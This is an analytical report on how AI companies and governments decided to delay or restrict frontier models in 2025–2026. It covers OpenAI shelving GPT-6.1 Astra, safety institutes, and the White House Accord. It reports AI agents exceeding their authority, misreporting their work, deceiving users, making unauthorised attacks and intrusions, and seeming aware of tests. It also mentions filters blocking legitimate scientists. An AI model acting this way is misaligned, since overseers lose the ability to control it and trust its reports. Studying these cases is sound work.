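It's easier to check whether a company published a promised safety report than whether its safeguards work. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July and published a safety document for it in August.

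Google and OpenAI relied on definitions to explain missing or late reports. If a company can call a widely available model "experimental", or decide for itself which of its models are at the frontier, it can fail to publish a report without admitting that it broke a rule. This doesn't show that the models were dangerous or untested. But when a report comes out weeks after a launch, people outside the company can't use it to object before the launch.

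### Thresholds that companies acted on

Companies have sometimes applied the safeguards tied to a risk threshold before they were sure a model had reached it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 standard, with automated filters for dangerous conversations and stronger protection of the model's weights. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

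These precautions took staff time and computing power, and the filters sometimes block legitimate scientists. Neither company had a clear test result that required the precautions, so the frameworks probably affected their decisions. But both companies could add the safeguards and still launch their models. A framework is harder to follow when adequate safeguards for a model don't exist yet. Anthropic's old policy required a pause in that case.

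Anthropic now relies partly on softer targets, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that could get past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. A public deadline can evidently help safety staff get resources even when nobody can enforce it. But Anthropic chose this target itself and was moderately confident from the start that it could meet it.

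## Which models and training runs have been held back, and who decided?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all held back an AI model or some of the work behind one. In their announcements, the companies usually say "we" or an executive made the decision, and it's hard to find an announcement that credits a safety committee, trust or advisory group.

The table covers decisions that became public between April and November. It is probably incomplete, because a company can shelve a model without telling anyone.

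| Date (2026) | Held back | How long | Stated reason | Said to have decided | Safety body or framework named | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Claude Mythos, apart from a limited release of Mythos Preview in April | About four months | Misuse for hacking | Anthropic | None known | Company's |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI; Altman announced it | Preparedness Framework | Company's |
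| August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Improving alignment and security | Anthropic | None known | Company's |
| From September | GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber features | Open-ended, with gradual access | Critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Company's |
| By September | Meta's Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security | Meta; Zuckerberg disclosed it | None known | Company's |
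| Late September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | At most about seven weeks | Agents exceeding their instructions | OpenAI | None known | Company's |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; a successor came out on 17 November | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its work | OpenAI; Saachi Jain announced it | None | Company's, after a press report |
| 30 September | Wide access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | Google | None known | Company's |
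| 30 November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | None known | Company's |
| 30 November | General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Misuse | Anthropic | None known | Company's |
| 30 November | Use of new Anthropic models to help build their successors | 14 days each | Slowing self-improvement | Anthropic | None known | Company's |

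Some of these decisions withheld much less than others. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra but restricted part of what it could do. The public version refuses requests such as writing working code to exploit a software flaw, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, as National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* explains. Managers are more likely to agree to a partial restriction because it costs a company much less than cancelling a launch.

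Google's restriction is the hardest to interpret. A company may limit early access because the model is dangerous, because the company is short of computing power, or because it wants a few customers to find the faults. Google didn't hold back its other models for long. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

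### Two launches that went ahead

OpenAI has also released models when its own staff or testers had doubts. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that safety staff felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) two weeks after the launch, too late for the committee to intervene.

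The committee did exist in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated tests and small user trials looked good, so OpenAI released the update on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Management had promised to brief the committee on major releases, but may not have counted a routine update as one.

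In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had made the wrong call and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials went well. It had a chance to keep that promise 17 months later, with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes her as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

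Jain said OpenAI had to balance laziness, where a model gives up on difficult tasks, against excessive persistence, where it may ignore restrictions to finish them. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at respecting limits. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model sometimes misstated which actions it had taken, started tasks without the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also deceived users more often than the previous version did.

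Nobody has said publicly who made the final decision. Associated Press (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning OpenAI apparently made it without any outside authority. None of these accounts mentions the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If OpenAI followed its usual procedure, the SAG made a recommendation and Altman or his delegate decided, but this is a guess based on the rules.

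The SSC may have had an undisclosed role in this decision. The two formal delays that its chair, Zico Kolter, described in court came earlier, so neither could have been for GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI hadn't announced the committee's role in either delay, so the committee can evidently ask for one without the public knowing.

OpenAI kept the underlying base model and planned to train it further with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and to build later GPT-6 models from it. InfoCity reports that the training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hasn't said whether employees could still use the finished model for their own work.

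Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but mentioned the "extremely high bar" only for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A lower bar for internal use may be reasonable if OpenAI monitors its employees' use more closely. But a model that tends to exceed its instructions can be dangerous before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested.

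OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, would have passed. On the day OpenAI shelved the new version, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by inventing identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. According to The Next Web, the institute had also tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the result doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour. OpenAI nonetheless kept selling GPT-6 Astra.

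The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks after the announcement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, a category covering a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. So OpenAI shelved one version because of how it behaved, then released another with more dangerous capabilities. The two decisions are consistent if GPT-6.2 Astra respects its limits better, but outsiders can't tell without comparable test results for both versions.

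### Four explanations for a delay

A safety body may have ordered a delay or only recommended it. Executives may have applied the company's framework without an order or advice from a safety body. Pressure from politicians, investors, staff petitions or the public may also have forced them to act. More than one of these can be true of the same delay.

| Decision | A body ordered it | A body advised it | Executives applied the framework | Outside pressure forced it |
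|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back | No evidence | No evidence | Possible | Little sign |
| OpenAI's August pause | No evidence | Likely for Astra | Well supported for Astra | Probably contributed |
| Anthropic's suspended tests | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear | Possible, after intrusions became public |
| Astra's restricted cyber features | No evidence | Likely | Well supported | Little sign |
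| Muse delayed | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September pause | No evidence | Possible | Unclear | Probably contributed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No evidence | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Argon restricted | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's November measures | No evidence | Possible | The policy didn't require the training delay | Possible, though investors had reason to oppose them |

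OpenAI could show that the SSC ordered a delay by publishing the committee's dated decision and management's earlier plan to go ahead. No comparable documents are public for any case in the table.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably advised on Astra, unless the company ignored its own procedure. To show that the advice mattered, OpenAI would have to publish the group's recommendation and what managers had planned to do before reading it.

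If executives applied a framework, there should be a test result and a pre-existing rule. It would also help to know whether they made the same decision about a similar model without outside scrutiny. The best evidence of outside pressure would be a change of plan after a meeting with officials or investors, without any new test results. There is public evidence of a threshold for Astra, but the meetings and original launch plans remain private.

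### OpenAI's August and September pauses

The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August that OpenAI was pausing some internal work on its Astra model. OpenAI's framework is the most likely explanation for the slowdown, which came when the company couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability.

But the framework can't explain everything OpenAI did that summer. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. New monitoring rules also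 covered the training of models less capable than Astra, which suggests that the attack itself influenced management.

Under those rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert was false, and the company expected them to pause the work if they couldn't. This may give safety staff more authority over training than a part-time committee has, because being unsure is enough reason to stop the work. In June, by contrast, staff had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and let it continue. The new rule will only help if teams can pause an expensive training run without suffering for it later.

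Pressure was also growing outside the company's formal safety process. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that in late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition calling for a way to slow development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, in comments viewed more than 150 million times. Altman told staff that week that OpenAI might slow down, preferably along with its rivals.

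Altman may still have wanted to slow down himself. OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Executives who already wanted to slow down may have found it easier to defend a pause when their staff and the public were worried too.

OpenAI announced its wider training pause in late September, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it judged for itself whether they were good enough. By 17 November it had resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg calls the pause brief but says OpenAI had "only recently" resumed, so the length is uncertain.

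The timing of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement fits more than one explanation. It came the day before OpenAI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the company had a political reason to look responsible, but also the day before its annual developer conference, when a cancelled flagship model was embarrassing. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update gives a simpler explanation, because deception was the sort of fault it had said would block a launch. That promise was separate from the Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds measure what a model can do rather than how honestly it reports its work.

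### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's six-week training delay looks more voluntary, since its Responsible Scaling Policy apparently didn't require one. Amodei said the delay didn't follow an incident, or even a credible concern that one had occurred.

The dates rule out some other causes of the delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It told regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, so the formal finding can't have triggered the delay, though managers may have expected the finding. Shareholders' complaints after the company went public on 19 November also came too late to have caused it.

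Anthropic's board must have known about the delay, because American law requires a majority of directors to sign a prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust controls a majority of the board's seats. The directors might have insisted on the delay, suggested it, or merely approved management's plan. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing what management proposed before the board discussed it.

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting new models help build their successors, but the wait doesn't apply to safety research. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competition.

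As a rough example, suppose a company trains a better model every 70 days, and each one speeds up research. With a 14-day wait, the company would use the older model for a fifth of that time and the new one for the rest. A 60-day wait would leave only 10 days to use the new model before the next one is trained. With a 90-day wait, the new model would be out of date before researchers could use it. Anthropic's wait gives people some time to study a model, but it would slow self-improvement far less than the law Amodei proposes.

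### What the delays cost

Companies don't publish enough to calculate what these decisions cost, but several clearly had costs. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Its monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the models it monitors. If those models used 30% of the company's computing power, the total would rise by about 6%.

Mathur reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. They had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called the setbacks to using and releasing models "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead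 by holding back Mythos.

OpenAI lost ground to competitors while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so the company might have fallen behind on those measures even if it had released the model. Customers who wanted a better Astra waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

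### Are the delays marketing?

Sceptics suspect that companies call their models too dangerous to release in order to advertise the models' power. Jackson thinks such claims have helped AI companies in the past, but doubts this explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra. Investors were reacting badly to safety concerns, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The faults Jain described, including the model misreporting its own work, would also put off most customers.

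A pause in training might also suit a company that is short of computing power, because it could free chips for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was so heavily used. Freeing chips might have made the September pause easier for OpenAI, but it can't explain the August pause, which OpenAI announced before Astra was on sale.

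Tech Trenches makes a stronger case against Anthropic's announcement. Outsiders never saw the original training date, and they can't check when training starts or what would satisfy Anthropic. The company kept releasing its main products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay first appeared in the prospectus as a risk for investors, and Amodei later presented it as a safety measure.

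Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The early disclosure also weakens the idea that Anthropic delayed training for publicity, since a list of risk factors is a poor place to seek it. A company can also make a decision for safety reasons and then try to get as much credit for it as possible.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches reads this as a sign that investors didn't think the six-week delay would hurt the company, but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise is even weaker evidence because the delay had been public since October, so investors would already have taken it into account.

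Other critics think Anthropic wants to improve its market position through regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier laboratories would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. That motive might explain why Amodei wants a law, but not why Anthropic would delay its own training while Google kept releasing models.

Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their most advanced internal models can ever be released safely. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would hurt the company more than the original delay and would be harder to dismiss as publicity, especially if an outside evaluator could confirm what still needed fixing.

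## Why do governments create named AI safety bodies, and what can those bodies compel?

Governments create AI safety bodies mainly to learn about a technology that private companies control, though reassuring voters and avoiding blame probably matter too. Most of these bodies can't compel a company to do anything. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception. The United States forced Anthropic to restrict two models in 2026, but it used export law.

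### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that officials need to understand AI before they can regulate it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the state first needs its own experts to study advanced systems, and their findings will "then inform our regulatory framework". If that was the plan, legal powers should have followed once the experts were in place. But in April 2026 a minister still described the institute's role as building evidence for government decisions, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Laws take time to write, so the delay doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that something else is keeping the institute weak.

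The political scientist Murray Edelman offered a less flattering explanation in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He noticed that regulatory laws often gave the public little of what they promised, but the public stopped complaining. He argued that a new law or agency calms large, unorganised groups, which worry about a threat but can't follow the details, while small, organised groups such as the regulated companies do follow the details and get much of what they want. Similarly, a voter may hear that government scientists test AI models but not that the scientists can't stop a release. If the British institute was meant to keep people quiet, it hasn't worked well in Parliament, where two committees called for binding AI laws in 2026.

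Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) starts from the premise that politicians lose more from a failure than they gain from an equal success. They therefore delegate risky decisions or avoid making them. After an accident, a minister can shift blame to an expert institute, and the institute can say it never approved the model. Tests can miss dangers, which is also a good scientific reason not to certify models. Fear of blame can also produce stronger bodies, since a minister who expects to be blamed for a catastrophe might want a regulator with a veto, like the ones that approve medicines.

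Terry Moe opens *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) with the claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." He argues that opponents who can't block an agency often have enough votes to demand limits on it. When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, for example, it gave enforcement to the Labor Department, research to an institute in a different department, and appeals to a separate commission. Even an agency's supporters may restrict it with detailed rules, because they fear what their opponents would do with it after the next election.

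Britain has something like the research institute without the enforcement agency. Moe's theory doesn't fit perfectly, because the British and American institutes came from executive decisions rather than a bargain in the legislature. That made them quick to set up, but a new government can also rename, move or close them without legislators' approval.

### What each body can demand

| Body | What it can demand by law | What companies give voluntarily | Money and people |
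|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), since 2023 | Nothing | Access to models, often before release | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded in 2023 under another name | Nothing | Access to models under agreements | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| US homeland security department's AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 to 2025 | Nothing | Advice from its members | 22 founding members, including AI companies' chief executives |
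| US Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 | Nothing known | Consultation | Four senior officials; no known budget |
| EU AI Office, since 2024 | Documents, access to models, safeguards, restrictions and withdrawal from the EU market; fines | Cooperation under a code of practice | More than 125 staff in 2025, not all working on safety |

The budgets are for different years, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Yet AISI has no legal power over the companies, and the office that does has to share its staff among many other tasks.

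The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, run its own tests on a model, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model or take it off the EU market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

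However, a company can launch a model without the Commission's permission. An order would also cover only the EU market, so it would do little about a model that a company was training or using internally in California. The powers were four months old in December 2026, so it's too early to say how willing the Commission is to use them.

The Super Intelligence Force may have no power of its own, but some of its members do. President Trump created it on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the force's leaders. The commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to AI Central, planned to compel their executives to testify.

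A safety body created by executive decision has little protection from a later administration. The Biden administration set up the homeland security board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The board published one framework, in November 2024. Two months later, the Trump administration dismissed its members, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees.

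### What the new names changed

The British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Neither institute had any legal power before or after the renaming, but it changed what they worked on.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work wouldn't change. But his department said the institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute also gained a new team on criminal misuse.

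Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Safety Institute's remit. His concern was fair, because when the AI Safety Institute opened in 2023, the prime minister promised that it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The change mattered less for catastrophic risks, because Kyle still wanted the institute to study how AI might undermine human control, as he said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

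The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that regulation had been holding innovators back, but the institute had never had the power to regulate. It kept its voluntary testing role and gained two nationalistic ones: assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies. That September, it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

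Britain reorganised its institute again in July 2026. On his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the department it belonged to and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The move brought it closer to the prime minister. However, Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The institute depends on technical staff whom AI companies also want to hire, so such departures could weaken it more than a change of name would.

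### Access that depends on goodwill

A safety body without legal powers depends on companies to keep giving it access. AISI had trouble getting that access from early on. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report which found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be its focus.

In September 2026 the American government also hindered AISI's testing. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month without letting AISI test it first. Then the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release earlier that month, so it lost access quite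 suddenly.

The White House soon restored Britain's access to new AI models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and by October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

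No published law or order seems to have required the companies to shut out AISI. But the companies had good reason to take a White House request seriously, because the same administration had already used export controls against one of them that summer. So a government can have a lot of influence over AI companies even if its safety institute has none. Britain has much less leverage, since no major AI developer is headquartered there.

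### The White House Accord

The American government has mostly asked companies to check themselves. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, 17 months after he revoked Biden's order, which had placed requirements on developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

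*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the one-page Accord.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and after deployment, and keeps them from breaking into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
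4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These layers could help a board learn about dangers that management hasn't mentioned. But the company chooses its own auditor, and the government doesn't prescribe a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and nobody has to show them to the government or the public.

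Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Supporters can reasonably say that it gets six competitors to accept an outside check without waiting for Congress, and that the text leaves room to turn the measures into law later. Crowell & Moring see it as part of a longer tradition, since Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. Critics see that history as part of the problem, because models are now much more powerful and the commitments are still voluntary.

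Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster". AI Central notes that the 308-word text relies on "should" and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalty for a company that does nothing. It also includes less than some signatories had just publicly requested. Anthropic, for example, had wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies.

The government answered the complaint about deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. CNA gives the resulting dates.

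| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have had a board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they leave little time for a serious review. An auditor hired on December 31 would have at most a month to examine a company before its board committee met. The committee might also be reviewing compliance with standards that took effect that same day. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, so they could probably meet the January target without creating new ones. Whom the companies hire and what they let the auditors see will be more useful evidence.

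### Has a government changed a release?

The clearest case is the American action against Anthropic in June 2026. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a *Financial Times* report, officials had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The government then banned foreign nationals from using the models, including employees of American AI companies. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks. This was separate from Anthropic's own decision to hold Mythos back earlier in the year.

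The ban shows that evidence of a weak safeguard can take a product off the market if somebody with legal power acts on it. It is weaker evidence about safety institutes, because the power came from export law, which is meant to control what foreigners can obtain. A ban on foreign users also doesn't stop Americans from misusing the same model. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, thought it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to resort to such a law. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) describes his bill, which would require companies to report incidents and would establish official responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown.

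The institutes' tests have mostly led developers to fix flaws. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Narayan described AISI's purpose similarly, telling Computer Weekly that the government tests leading systems with their developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

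Companies have good reason to welcome repairs like these, which cost little, make the product safer and save embarrassment later. They aren't evidence that an institute can get a company to give up a launch. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is a harder test of its influence. The institute examined the model before release, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and AISI did not publish its finding about unauthorised attacks in simulations until 25 days after the launch. OpenAI did restrict the public version's hacking abilities, perhaps in response to private warnings, but neither side has published enough to show whether AISI influenced that decision.

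### What the companies told Parliament

On 13 October 2026, a House of Commons committee asked four AI companies what they would do if Britain's intelligence services or AISI found a model dangerous. Lord Booth-Smith, who heads Anthropic's policy work in Europe, said the company would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Tom Duff Gordon, his counterpart at OpenAI, said his company would investigate at once and could stop deploying or training the model, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

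Both men added that they don't always control a model once another company is hosting it. The larger problem is that each company would decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing. With Astra, for example, OpenAI could have argued that AISI had tested a version without its usual cyber filters, so the results didn't apply to the product on sale. That argument is reasonable, and AISI has no authority to overrule it. A promise to act on convincing evidence is most useful when the danger is obvious, but a company would probably act then even without the promise.

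Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's scrapping of GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks earlier as proof that the company takes safety seriously. "We found it didn't refuse enough," he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He presented this as OpenAI's own decision and did not credit a government tester.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the same hearing that the institute doesn't certify, approve or reject models, and that it couldn't stop a company from publishing a model the institute thought dangerous. The most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office agreed that the regime was voluntary for now. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) also reports that Booth-Smith and Duff Gordon both supported some mandatory rules, while the witnesses from Google DeepMind and Meta wouldn't commit themselves. Companies that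 wanted AISI only as a substitute for law would be unlikely to ask for legislation, so Edelman's theory fits some of the four companies better than others.

The committee later recommended a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause risky training and tests, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service already in use. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. AISI's scientists could keep a cooperative relationship with the companies because the regulator would issue the orders. But this would also separate research from enforcement, much as Congress did with workplace safety in 1970, so the regulator would need a legal right to AISI's findings and enough experts to understand them.

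In late November Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The committee can decide whether the government introduces a bill, but it can't order a company to delay a model.

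## Can a body run by the industry police its own members?

An industry body can police its members if it can inspect and punish them, and it usually needs a government regulator to back it. AI companies have two joint bodies, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, and neither seems able to punish its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a third, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but they haven't said how it would enforce its standards.

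### Why members cheat

If one AI company causes a serious accident, voters and legislators may turn against the whole industry. Each company therefore benefits when the others are careful but can save money by being less careful itself, which economists call free riding.

Suppose an industry body has five member companies. Each company that adopts a safeguard spends 10 and reduces the industry's expected damage by 30, or 6 per member. If all five adopt it, each gains 5 × 6 − 10 = 20. But a company that drops the safeguard while the other four keep it gains 4 × 6 = 24. Every member therefore has an incentive to drop it, and if they all do, none of them gains anything.

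A company gains 4 by cheating in this example, so if inspectors catch half the cheats, any fine above 8 makes cheating unprofitable. Companies also gain less by cheating in a smaller group. With three members, each bears a third of the damage, so a company that pays for the safeguard gets 10 back and breaks even. This is encouraging for AI, because few companies build frontier models. However, the calculation leaves out harm to the public. If the safeguard cost 40 per company, the members would jointly reject it, even if it also spared the public 100.

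A body that cannot punish its members may also attract careless companies. A careless company has more to gain from the reputation that membership brings than a company people already trust, and it has to change little to join if nobody checks its conduct.

### The chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes for all its members, who assessed their own progress. The association could in theory expel a company that ignored the codes, but it relied on persuasion.

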